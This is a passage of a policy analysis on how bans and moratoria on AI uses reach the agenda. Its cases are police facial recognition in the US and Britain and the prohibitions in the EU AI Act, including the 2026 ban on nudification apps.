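Refusals can also go unrecorded. One professional interviewed by Anthis and colleagues said a government had offered his company a project to automate decisions on university scholarships. He blocked it and tried to persuade the government that it was a very bad idea. A researcher who read only the company's published principles would not learn about this refusal.

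Official texts can also overstate what governments are likely to do. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* warns that national strategies often contain ambitious language that governments may be unable to carry out. A strategy may therefore mention a ban that no one is preparing.

Another problem is that most of these studies have no separate category for bans when they code texts. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a new tool for legislators that also lacks one. The tool scores proposals by how strongly they emphasise each of five goals, such as civil rights or national security, but not by how restrictive they are. A ban on police facial recognition and a duty to report its error rates could therefore get similar scores for civil rights.

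| Study | Texts | Where a ban would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Migineishvili and colleagues | 18 state committee reports | No category |
| Imbrie and colleagues | 125,567 news articles on AI | Within the Killer Robots frame |
| Schiff | Tweets and newspaper articles, 2017 to 2019 | Probably within the ethics frame |
| Anthis and colleagues | News articles, tweets and interviews | On the slow-down side of a debate about speed |
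| *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* | African AI strategies | Probably under a "cautious" tone |
| Carvão and colleagues | AI policy proposals | Under whichever goal the ban serves |

Schwab and colleagues catalogued AI provisions in twenty jurisdictions and counted prohibitions separately, but they studied what governments had adopted or announced, not what those governments had considered.

Researchers could reread the 18 state reports and record whether each one recommends a ban or pause, rejects it with reasons, mentions it without taking a position, or leaves it out. They could then ask the committees that left it out for their drafts and minutes, and interview some of their members.

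## Facial recognition in the United States and Britain

Official reports rarely record why they leave out a ban, but there is better evidence on police facial recognition. American councils and legislatures have voted on bans, passed several and later loosened some of them. The British government has published the options it considered and the questions it put to the public.

### Error rates and two responses to them

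In 2018, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested how accurately commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified people as male or female. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No product got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, but the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% for Microsoft's product, 34.5% for Face++'s and 34.7% for IBM's.

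Classifying a face by gender is a different task from matching it to a watchlist. In December 2019, the US government's standards agency, NIST, published tests of 189 face-matching algorithms. Many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, although some of the most accurate showed hardly any difference.

Companies could reduce these errors. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the gender test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% and IBM's to 17%. These improvements weakened objections based on errors, but more accurate software is also better at identifying everyone in a crowd.

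Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for regulation of facial recognition on the company's blog in July 2018. He listed questions for Congress, all about how people should use the technology, such as whether a person should check the software's results, whether police systems should meet a minimum standard of accuracy, and whether shops should put up notices. In December, Smith proposed a law with independent testing, human review and court orders for tracking a particular person. He argued that without such a law, responsible companies would lose business to less careful rivals. In 2020 he compared a ban to a meat cleaver and regulation to a scalpel.

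In August 2018, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger asked whether society should have facial recognition at all. Their essay *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* argues that people cannot easily hide or change their faces, and that governments already hold photographs of most adults. Many cities already have cameras, so they need only add software to track people. Hartzog and Selinger wanted a ban before the technology became entrenched, because they expected rules such as warrant requirements to fail gradually. Agencies would buy systems for a few accepted purposes, and each new purpose would look like a small extension of the last, until the technology was too established to remove.

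Microsoft and the two academics were addressing the public and legislators, and could not set policy themselves. A city council was the first body to act on the academics' question.

### A ban in San Francisco and conditions in Washington State

On 14 May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The supervisors had to decide whether the city should have the technology, and their ordinance states that the technology's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". It also required departments to get the board's approval before buying other surveillance equipment, so it combined a ban with a licensing system.

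Kingdon's theory that a proposal needs a workable draft before it can succeed fits this case well. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had been promoting a model law on police surveillance since 2016, so campaigners in San Francisco could add a ban to an existing text. The ban also did not require anyone to give up a tool they used every day, since the police department said it had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017.

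As first drafted, the ordinance did not allow city employees to have phones that unlocked by recognising their owner's face, and the board had to amend it within months. Enforcement was also imperfect. In 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that San Francisco officers had asked other police forces to run searches for them at least five times since the ban, without getting a match. That is few for a large city over five years, so the ban seems to have prevented most use, though the newspaper could count only the requests that left a record.

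Washington State's legislature considered a different question, namely what conditions to set on state and local agencies' use of facial recognition. Its 2020 law, which Microsoft supported, requires an agency to publish a report on its planned use, test the system in realistic conditions and train its staff. A person must review decisions that have legal effects, and police generally need a warrant to identify or track people in real time. The bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft at the time. The ACLU's state branch wanted a moratorium and opposed the bill.

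Legislators in Microsoft's home state knew that a ban was an option because the ACLU had asked for one, so Microsoft's framing probably did not keep it off the agenda. The law they passed also did not stop local governments from going further. In June 2021, the council of King County, which includes Seattle and Microsoft's headquarters, banned its own agencies from using the technology. The county's voters are more left-wing than those in the rest of the state, which may explain the difference between the two decisions as well as framing does.

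### Company moratoria and wrongful arrests

The killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 changed the debate within weeks. On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it would no longer sell general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later, Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition product for a year, to give Congress time to pass a law. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. Executives were deciding whether their own companies should supply the police for now, and they did not have to persuade a legislature.

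Congress passed no such law, and Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021. But specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI and NEC did not join the moratoria, so police could still buy the technology. In 2023, IBM won a contract worth about £55 million for a British government biometrics system that includes facial matching. The moratoria show that a tragedy can suddenly put a pause on the political agenda, but they restrained police much less than a law would have.

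That same June, the ACLU publicized the arrest of Robert Williams. Detroit police had run a blurred image of a shoplifter through facial recognition software, which wrongly suggested Williams, a Black man, as a match. A security contractor who had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams at home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Other people, most of them Black, have since sued American police forces over similar arrests.

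Williams sued in federal court, where the question was whether the police had violated his rights. The city settled in June 2024 for $300,000. Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone solely on the basis of a facial recognition result, or of a photo line-up that directly followed one, and to review cases going back to 2017. A lawsuit about a mistaken arrest can produce strict conditions of use like these fairly easily, because both sides can agree on what went wrong. It is poorly suited to producing a ban, since officers could have avoided this arrest by investigating properly. Williams had written in 2020 that he would not want his daughters' faces in a government database even if the software became accurate, but the settlement did not address that objection.

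### Reversals and the federal bill

Some bans did not last. In 2021, Virginia forbade local police to use facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. A year later, the legislature authorised it for a list of purposes, including identifying suspects. Police must use software that scores at least 98% in federal accuracy tests, may not treat a match alone as grounds for arrest, and may not use the technology to track people live in public.

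Virginia resembles the case in the agenda-setter model where prohibition is the default. The police and their supporters needed a new law before police could use facial recognition, and they accepted substantial restrictions to get one. In most states, where use was legal by default, police needed no law and faced fewer limits. The comparison is only suggestive, because a legislature willing to ban the technology in 2021 probably contained many members who favoured strict rules anyway.

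New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020. Murders rose from about 120 in 2019 to more than 200 in 2021, and in July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let detectives request searches for suspects in violent crimes. The question was still whether police should have the technology, rather than how they should use it, but the council answered it differently when fear of crime was greater.

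The *Washington Post* reported in 2025 that New Orleans police had also received live alerts from a private camera network for about two years, although the 2022 ordinance did not allow such surveillance. The police superintendent had paused the alerts shortly before the report. Supporters of a ban can cite this as an example of the gradual expansion that Hartzog and Selinger predicted. Opponents can reply that it shows how weak a prohibition is when officers find the technology useful and nobody checks whether they comply.

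Members of Congress first introduced a federal moratorium bill in June 2020. It would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress expressly allowed it by law, and would have withheld some grants from states and cities without similar rules. Members reintroduced a moratorium bill on 25 September 2026, formally putting the question of whether to allow the technology before Congress again. But a bill can exist for years without being a real option, because the leaders of each house and its committees decide which bills get a vote. This one will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

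The table compares the questions that American public bodies considered.

| Year | Who decided | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | San Francisco Board of Supervisors | May city departments use facial recognition? | Ban |
| 2019 | California legislature | May police use it with body cameras? | Three-year moratorium, which lapsed in 2023 |
| 2020 | Washington State legislature | Under what conditions may agencies use it? | Reports, tests, human review and warrants |
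| 2021 | King County Council | May county agencies use it? | Ban |
| 2021 | Virginia legislature | May local police use it without the legislature's approval? | Ban until the legislature approves |
| 2022 | Virginia legislature | For which purposes may police use it? | Listed purposes, with an accuracy standard |
| 2022 | New Orleans City Council | May police use it to investigate violent crimes? | Partial repeal of the 2020 ban |
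| 2024 | Federal court in Michigan | Did Detroit police violate Williams's rights? | Settlement with limits on arrests |

All the bans in the table came from bodies that asked "may they?", almost by definition. But in California and New Orleans, asking that question did not produce a lasting ban. California's moratorium expired because its supporters needed a new majority to extend it, while its opponents only had to wait.

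### The British government's questions

Britain has no equivalent of San Francisco's ordinance, and its best-known dispute over facial recognition went to court. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident represented by Liberty, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force had used it unlawfully. Gikay (2026) explains in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* that police had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. The Home Office correctly cites the same judgment as confirming that police have a legal basis for using the technology. The court objected to the rules rather than to the technology, so ministers could respond by improving the rules.

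The British government consulted the public on facial recognition from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. By then, ten police forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition. Police also ran more than 25,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a month on the national database, comparing images from crime scenes with photographs of people they had arrested.

The Home Office's options assessment considered only keeping the existing framework or creating a new one, not a ban or a moratorium. The officials' longlist had the same two options.

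A ban would have done badly even if officials had included it among the options. They judged the options against four objectives, one of which was that police should "make the most of that technology" while following the rules. Another aim was to support the government's plan for fast and wide adoption of AI. A ban could not meet either aim, however much it protected privacy, so the choice of objectives ruled it out before anyone compared the options.

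Officials and ministers knew that a pause had been proposed. In 2019, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for a moratorium until Parliament had passed a law. In 2022, an independent review by the barrister Matthew Ryder recommended suspending live facial recognition in public places until there was a binding code of practice. The Home Office welcomed Ryder's review in its consultation paper. Ministers still left a pause out of the options, and the assessment's account of its options does not explain why.

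An innocent explanation is that ministers had already concluded that the technology was valuable and that most people supported it. A government can reasonably decide its policy before consulting on the details, but people who disagreed with this decision had no obvious place to object.

None of the 17 questions in the Home Office consultation is about whether police should use facial recognition. Question 1 is about whether a new framework should apply to all police use of biometric technologies. Someone who opposes all use might agree because more law could mean more limits, or disagree because a clear law would give police more confidence to expand. An enthusiast could choose either answer for the opposite reasons, so the totals would be poor evidence of support for a ban.

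The questions also treat all kinds of facial recognition together. According to the paper, the new law must apply to every existing and possible use. But many critics want to ban only live facial recognition, which scans people who are not suspected of anything, and accept retrospective searches for serious crimes. These critics had to explain the distinction in their own words.

The form did allow some refusals. One question listed three reasons for searching other government databases, such as those holding passport photographs, and people could answer no to all three. Most questions also had space for comments, so respondents could argue for a ban, but they had to write out their case, while supporters of safeguards could tick a box.

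The way the paper framed disputes is clearest in its discussion of protests. In the text before Question 7, the Home Office says it wants to ensure "the technology can be used in a balanced way" that does not deter people from demonstrating. It suggests that police might use facial recognition on footage of a violent assault in a crowd, or before a protest if this helped to keep most people safe. Question 7 then asks "which factors do you think are relevant" when the government assesses interference with rights such as free assembly. Someone who thinks police should never use the technology at protests has to reject the introduction before answering.

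### How campaigners and regulators answered

Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) calls the consultation's failure to ask whether police should use these technologies at all "a significant missed opportunity". It also objects that the consultation assumes ever greater use, but still answers the consultation's questions.

In *Facial recognition consultation* (2026), a guide for members of the public, Liberty calls the view that police should never use live facial recognition "legitimate", but says it will seek the best safeguards it can because the Home Office and the police are committed to using the technology. This is close to what Bachrach and Baratz described, in which people moderate their demands because they expect stronger ones to fail, except that Liberty said so publicly. Liberty's submission did request regulation, but an official who counted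 it as support for regulation could be wrong about what Liberty's members would prefer.

Liberty's preference is hard to determine. It describes strict limits as a "sensible compromise" if the government insists on using the technology, which suggests it might accept a ban. But its submission says that the EU's rules, which forbid live use by police except for listed serious purposes, generally strike the right balance. Liberty wants Britain to copy that structure and forbid live use by default, with less strict conditions for retrospective searches.

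Liberty is less flexible about protests, where it rejects any use of facial recognition because demonstrators reveal their political views and may have good reasons to stay anonymous. It cites a 2019 report in which 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would avoid events where they knew police were using live facial recognition. People do not always do what they say in surveys, but even a much smaller effect would matter because the right to protest depends on people turning up.

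Liberty also distinguishes usefulness from necessity. A tool can help police catch criminals without being necessary, because police might have caught the same people in a less intrusive way. The distinction matters because European human rights law requires police to show that an interference with privacy is necessary. It also answers arguments based on arrest figures, which cannot show how many of the same people officers would have found without the cameras.

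Other campaigners asked for more. Privacy International wanted prohibitions on specific uses, including live facial recognition in public spaces. Statewatch had called for at least a halt to the rollout. It wanted "broad prohibitions" on live use by police and private companies, with an independent body approving any exceptions for police. In Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says a government serious about consulting would have halted police use until it had decided. Even so, the group's *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) welcomes the consultation and sets out how a legal framework should work.

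By the summer, several groups were concentrating on the conditions for using facial recognition. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports a joint letter in which digital rights groups told the Home Office what they considered the "minimum, necessary" protections. A group can sign such a letter and still favour a ban, but ministers who read only the letter would see a list of safeguards.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, took the government's side of the main question. Its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports "the responsible use" of facial recognition, provided that police use it lawfully, proportionately and transparently, with effective safeguards. The ICO enforces a law that allows people to process personal data if they meet certain conditions, so it would be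 expected to answer in terms of conditions. Its support is evidence that police could comply with data protection law, but weaker evidence about whether a society should want the cameras.

Another complaint about the consultation's scope, besides the missing ban, was that it left out private companies. Page writes in *Two cameras, two rules* that the Home Office "narrowly framed" it by proposing reforms only for law enforcement. A shopper may pass a police camera and a supermarket's within a minute, and Page argues for consistent standards for both. Leaving out private companies was permissive because it left them with fewer rules, and it could have been as important as leaving out a ban.

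### Gikay's case against bans and moratoria

Asress Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University of London, gives the fullest argument against stopping facial recognition. Gikay begins by noting that campaigners and academics also opposed CCTV cameras, which people now widely consider indispensable for solving crimes. On this view, proposals to ban facial recognition repeat the same mistake.

Gikay argues that if the British government had accepted earlier calls for a ban or moratorium, police could not have learned over several years how to deploy facial recognition safely. Gikay points to the arrests police have made with it and to two independent audits of whether the software treats different groups fairly.

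Gikay concludes more generally that good regulation needs evidence from real operations about accuracy, bias and other risks, and that a ban prevents anyone from collecting it. Gikay makes the same objection to a moratorium. Its supporters want police to wait until there are adequate safeguards, but Gikay argues that nobody can design those safeguards well until police have used the technology.

Gikay doubts that opponents would accept reasonable rules, and thinks that if they fail to get a ban, they are likely to demand so much paperwork and so many restrictions that the technology becomes useless. Gikay therefore wants evidence from practice to guide the law, rather than untested academic theories and the claims of "self-interested groups".

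The argument about evidence is the most persuasive, because laboratory tests cannot show how officers behave after an alert or how often they stop the wrong person on a crowded street. But a moratorium could allow small, supervised trials. A ban also provides evidence, because researchers can compare crime figures in a place that bans the technology with those in a similar place that allows it. They cannot do this if every force adopts facial recognition. Some people also object to scanning everyone in a crowd even when the software works perfectly, and field evidence cannot settle that objection.

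The comparison with CCTV has a similar limit. People may have accepted CCTV because it proved useful, or because it became normal before they could refuse it, and the history alone does not favour either explanation. Hartzog and Selinger would treat widespread acceptance as a sign of the entrenchment they feared.

A prediction about opponents' motives also cannot show that their proposals are bad. Liberty did move from the question of whether to allow facial recognition to proposing strict conditions on its use, as Gikay expected of such groups. But its main condition, independent approval, already applies to some other kinds of surveillance in Britain.

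Gikay is no advocate of unrestricted use. Gikay's proposal has four parts:

1. Police could use facial recognition to find vulnerable people, such as missing children, whether or not there has been a serious crime.
2. In other cases, they would need to be addressing a serious harm.
3. Minor offences, defined by their short maximum sentences or fines, could not on their own justify live deployments or searches of databases such as passport records.
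4. An independent body could authorise exceptions.

Gikay and Liberty both cite a 2023 case in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find a peaceful protester. Both would stop British police from deploying live facial recognition just to find people wanted for minor offences. But Liberty wants an independent body to approve every live deployment, while Gikay would leave most approvals to a senior police officer.

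This difference matters because the watchlists are large. Liberty reports that every list the Metropolitan Police used for a live deployment in 2025 contained between 14,919 and 16,883 people, with little variation between parts of London. Gikay's rule would let police include minor offenders if the operation mainly targeted serious offences. A list of 15,000 people will almost always contain some people suspected of serious offences, so the rule might stop very few deployments unless someone outside the police checked the purpose of each one.

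The table shows how far the submissions were from a simple choice between regulating and banning.

| Respondent | Should police use live facial recognition? | Who should approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Yes, responsibly and within data protection law | Not specified here |
| Gikay | Yes, mainly against serious offences | A senior officer, with an independent body for exceptions |
| Liberty | Only in listed serious cases, and never at protests | An independent body, every time |
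| Statewatch | In exceptional cases at most | An independent body that can refuse |
| Privacy International | Not in public spaces | No approval available there |

### What ministers decided

The government published its decision on 4 November 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 separate emails, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion. This was sensible, because people who answer consultations tend to have strong views. The form also had no question on whether police should use facial recognition, so the answers could not show directly how many respondents opposed all use.

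The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) concludes that there is public support for a specific legal framework, but that views differ on what it should contain. That support could easily include people who want a ban. Privacy International and Gikay both wanted new law, but for almost opposite purposes.

Besides creating the new watchdog, the government will write a statutory code of practice and, the Home Office announced, require rigorous independent testing of police technology for bias by age, gender and race. The rule requires officers to believe that wanted people could be present, but a typical London watchlist has more than 15,000 people on it. Police could therefore probably say this about most busy places, unless the code specifies how likely a wanted person's presence must be.

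Britain's promised facial recognition laws may make some uses unlawful. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* quotes the policing minister, Sarah Jones, as saying that she would not expect police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine. A law against that would be a ban on a defined use, although ministers did not present it as one.

The plan changed considerably in who the law would cover. In its consultation, the government had proposed a law for law enforcement only and asked whether people agreed. The final plan also covers some safeguarding work by other public bodies, and the government will write a separate code for businesses. Page and Liberty had both asked for wider coverage. Their arguments may not have caused the change, but the government changed its position on coverage after asking for views on it, and kept its position on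 whether police should have the technology, which it had not asked about.

The government continued to expand live facial recognition while the consultation was still open, announcing 40 new vans at a time when police had ten. Each month without a decision left more equipment in use and made a later ban more expensive.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan but describes live facial recognition as intrusive and in direct conflict with fundamental rights. Webster sees this conflict as a reason for clear legislation and safeguards, while Privacy International describes the technology in much the same way but concludes that it should be banned. Webster also asks who will decide whether a particular application is effective and acceptable. If the new watchdog gets that power,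 it could consider whether to forbid a use that the consultation took for granted.

### Crime, cost and who has the authority

Framing clearly affected what the British government asked, but it is harder to show that different questions would have led to a different law. Ministers wanted to expand the technology, most people in their survey supported police use, and the ruling party controlled the House of Commons. Even if ministers had listed a ban as an option and received many arguments for it, they could have rejected it.

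Crime gives politicians a strong reason to allow police facial recognition. The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that recorded crime there was 10.5% lower than a year earlier. The fall could have other causes, since the figures include no comparison with similar places that had no cameras. But a minister who ended the scheme would have to explain why police had stopped finding suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. The minister would also find it harder to point to people who benefit from privacy than to people who would have been victims of crime.

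The same pressure existed in New Orleans, where councillors reversed a ban they had passed themselves. They had already heard the arguments for a ban, so unfamiliarity with those arguments cannot explain the reversal.

Places differed partly because some had more to lose from a ban. San Francisco gave up a technology that its police said they were not using. Detroit had bought a system in 2017 for about $1 million. In September 2019, four months after San Francisco's ban, Detroit's police commissioners approved rules that allowed continued use but limited searches to serious crimes and ruled out live surveillance. The two cities also differ in crime and politics, but the contrast fits the idea that a ban is easiest before a technology has users, budgets and successes.

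Hartzog and Selinger would see this as a reason to ban early. Gikay could reply that early bans succeed because nobody yet knows what they are giving up. Both may be right, and a moratorium with supervised trials would partly address both concerns. However, the police would usually run such trials, and they have an interest in the result because they gain a tool and funding. Companies gain a market. These interests would have favoured continued use whichever question the Home Office had asked.

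The effect of a frame also depends on whether the people who adopt it have the authority to act on it. In January 2023, the council of Newham, a London borough, voted unanimously for police to suspend live facial recognition until there were stronger safeguards. Like San Francisco's supervisors, its members had considered whether the technology should be in use and answered no. San Francisco's supervisors could bind their police by ordinance, but a London borough cannot give orders to the Metropolitan Police, so Newham's vote changed nothing.

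Framing seems to have had the most independent influence on the debate over bias. Liberty recounts that in December 2025 the Home Office revealed that, at certain settings, its retrospective search tool produced false positives for 9.9% of Black women and 0.1% of white women. Seven years after *Gender Shades*, critics could again cite a large difference between groups. The Home Office has since tested a new algorithm, which it describes as highly accurate and without bias, and police can start using it in 2027. If it performs as described, the government will have answered the most widely reported objection without considering a ban. Campaigners who relied mainly on error rates will then need to persuade people that the scanning itself is wrong.

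Parliament can soon consider that argument when it debates the Police Reform Bill, which will include the new framework but has yet to be introduced. Respondents to the consultation could only comment on the government's options, but members of Parliament can propose amendments, including a ban on live facial recognition or a moratorium until the watchdog is working. As in the agenda-setter model, such an amendment would pressure ministers only if it could win a majority, which would require many of the ruling party's members to rebel.

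## How uses of AI came to be prohibited in the European Union

Unlike the British consultation on facial recognition, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a permanent place for bans. Article 5 lists practices that the EU forbids in all 27 member states. The EU put live facial recognition by police on the list, with exceptions, after more than four years of drafts. It added AI systems that "undress" people in photographs about six months after a scandal.

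For most EU laws, the European Commission makes a proposal, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from national governments vote, have to agree on the final text.

### Four tiers

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, each with its own rule.

| Tier | Rule | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Forbidden, apart from stated exceptions | Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment | 2 February 2025, with additions on 2 December 2026 |
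| High-risk | Allowed with testing, record-keeping, human oversight and other safeguards | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products |
| Transparency duties | Allowed if people know that they are dealing with AI | Chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | Hardly any duties under the Act | An AI opponent in a video game | No date needed |

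The top two tiers are based on different ideas of harm. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the forbidden practices "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values". The rules for high-risk systems instead assume that safeguards can reduce the harm to an acceptable level.

Most of the prohibitions are narrow, and similar uses often fall into the high-risk tier. *Chapter II* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) forbids software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of a suspect if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

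The list makes a new ban easier to propose. The EU already forbids some uses of AI, so supporters don't have to persuade legislators that it should. They can also borrow the Act's definitions, fines and enforcement bodies, so much of the draft is ready before what Kingdon calls a policy window opens. The Commission must also review the list every year, so bans should come up even when nobody is campaigning for one. But it missed the first deadline, in August 2025, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026).

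The tiers also encourage officials to treat every other use as permitted, because an official assessing a new use asks which tier it belongs in, and three of the four tiers allow it. Safeguards are easier to add than bans because the Commission can put a new use on the high-risk list itself unless Parliament or the Council objects, while a new prohibition needs a full law. Because the tiers classify uses, a ban on developing a model that is too capable has no obvious place in them. The Act gives developers of general-purpose models separate duties, and it does not cover purely military systems.

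### Live facial recognition, 2020 to 2024

In January 2020, journalists obtained a draft Commission white paper, a document that sets out ideas for future laws. Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* quotes a passage about prohibiting facial recognition in public spaces "by private or public actors" for perhaps three to five years. During that time, officials would work out how to assess the technology and manage its risks.

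This was a loose moratorium. TechSpot's *The European Union considering temporary facial recognition ban* reports that the draft included exceptions for research and "for security purposes". Samsel (2020), in *European Union Contemplates Banning Facial Recognition For Three To Five Years*, notes that the draft also described the ban as a "far-reaching measure" that might hold back the technology. Commission officials had therefore considered a ban and seen reasons against it before the public knew about the idea.

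The final white paper, published in February, did not include the ban. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) links its removal to concerns that "various stakeholders" expressed after the leak, but does not name them. If somebody had suppressed the option, one would expect to find a deleted paragraph like this one, but there is no public record of who asked for the deletion. Officials had their own doubts and might have deleted it without any pressure.

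The ban was soon back on the agenda after its deletion. The Commission's questionnaire on the white paper let people answer that such systems should never operate in public spaces, an option the British form lacked. A general ban had the support of 28% of respondents. In late 2020, civil society groups launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign against biometric mass surveillance. In February 2021 they started an official EU petition, which got fewer than 100,000 of the million signatures needed to oblige the Commission to respond.

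In April 2021, the Commission proposed the AI Act. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the proposal banned subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, certain social scoring and certain live biometric identification by police. Biometric identification includes recognising people by their face, walk or voice. Police could still use it live to look for victims of crime, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes.

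Campaigners thought these exceptions would defeat the purpose of the ban. Cameras have to scan everyone who walks past to find one missing child, so a city needs the same equipment for permitted searches as for constant scanning. In June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities also called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces. In October, Parliament voted 377 to 248 for a non-binding resolution backing a ban on police use. The petition missed its own goal, but its demand now had official support. It is hard to tell how much of that support was due to the campaign.

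National governments, by contrast, agreed in the Council in December 2022 on a version that would also let police use live identification to protect critical infrastructure and to find suspects in a wider range of crimes. On 14 June 2023, Parliament adopted its own version of the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. That version removed every exception for live identification and extended the ban to private companies. Members rejected centre-right amendments that would have restored some exceptions.

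The two sides reached a compromise in December 2023. The table applies the main versions to four situations.

| Version | A shop scans its customers | Police look for a missing child live | Police look for a fraud suspect live | Police search recorded footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, January 2020 | Forbidden for 3 to 5 years | Perhaps allowed for "security purposes" | Perhaps allowed for "security purposes" | Unclear |
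| White paper, February 2020 | No new ban | No new ban | No new ban | No new ban |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Left mainly to data protection law | Allowed | Allowed if the maximum sentence is at least three years | Allowed as high-risk |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Only for serious crimes, with a court's approval |
| Final Act, 2024 | Left mainly to data protection law | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed as high-risk, with approval |

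The exception for suspects became narrower between 2021 and 2024. The Commission proposed 32 categories of crime, including fraud and corruption. The final Act lists 16, including murder, rape and armed robbery, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* shows that the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. But the exception for terrorism became wider. It now covers a "genuine and foreseeable" threat, and a foreseeable attack may be months away. A government that wanted to keep cameras running for a long time would probably rely on this exception.

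Under the final Act, live identification by police also remains completely banned in each country until that country passes a law allowing the exceptions. Even then, a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. But *Article 5* forbids only "the use of" live identification by police, whereas most of the other prohibitions also cover sale, so companies can still sell the systems to police.

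Parliament did not get its full ban, but its negotiators kept versions of other prohibitions it had added or widened. The final Act forbids employers and schools to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and forbids anyone to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. It prohibits eight kinds of practice, up from four in the 2021 proposal.

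### The nudification ban

Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes have existed since at least 2019, but the AI Act's drafters treated deepfakes as a matter of transparency. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), deepfakes must now be labeled. Labels can prevent deception, but a labeled fake nude still humiliates the person it shows.

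In *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, told Andrews that nobody had envisaged banning such apps. She said that bans "were considered almost toxic", especially by member states, and that governments would have considered one only after a massive scandal across several countries.

That scandal came around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Heinz and Batista Cabanas (2026), in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*, report that by early January Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that it produced three million in less than two weeks.

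Politicians soon called for a ban. On 8 January, *Grok's AI porn must stop* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026) quoted a liberal MEP who wanted "nudifiers" banned in Europe, "Full stop". A week later, 57 MEPs from the centre-right to the far left asked the Commission for a ban under the AI Act.

The Commission's first response was to enforce existing law. In late January it opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* describes the Commission as unconvinced that it needed a new prohibition. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports that the MEPs leading the work on the AI Act also left a ban out of their first draft.

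In March, the Commission told MEPs that the AI Act did not ban systems that generated sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026) quotes the Commission's reply, which also said that member states and MEPs were proposing to add such a ban. The Council proposed one on 13 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament followed on 26 March, and the two agreed on a joint text on 7 May.

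Legislators could move this fast because a suitable bill had already been proposed. In November 2025, the Commission had put forward the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the AI Act for companies. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the package's most urgent purpose was to postpone them. Legislators had to finish before that date, so an amendment about nudification was on a fast timetable for reasons unrelated to the scandal.

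This history suggests that a framing favourable to deployment does not always keep bans out. Officials had presented the Omnibus as help for businesses, yet it gained two new prohibitions within four months. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies them partly in business terms, on the grounds that an explicit ban would "bring clarity to providers and deployers" about their obligations.

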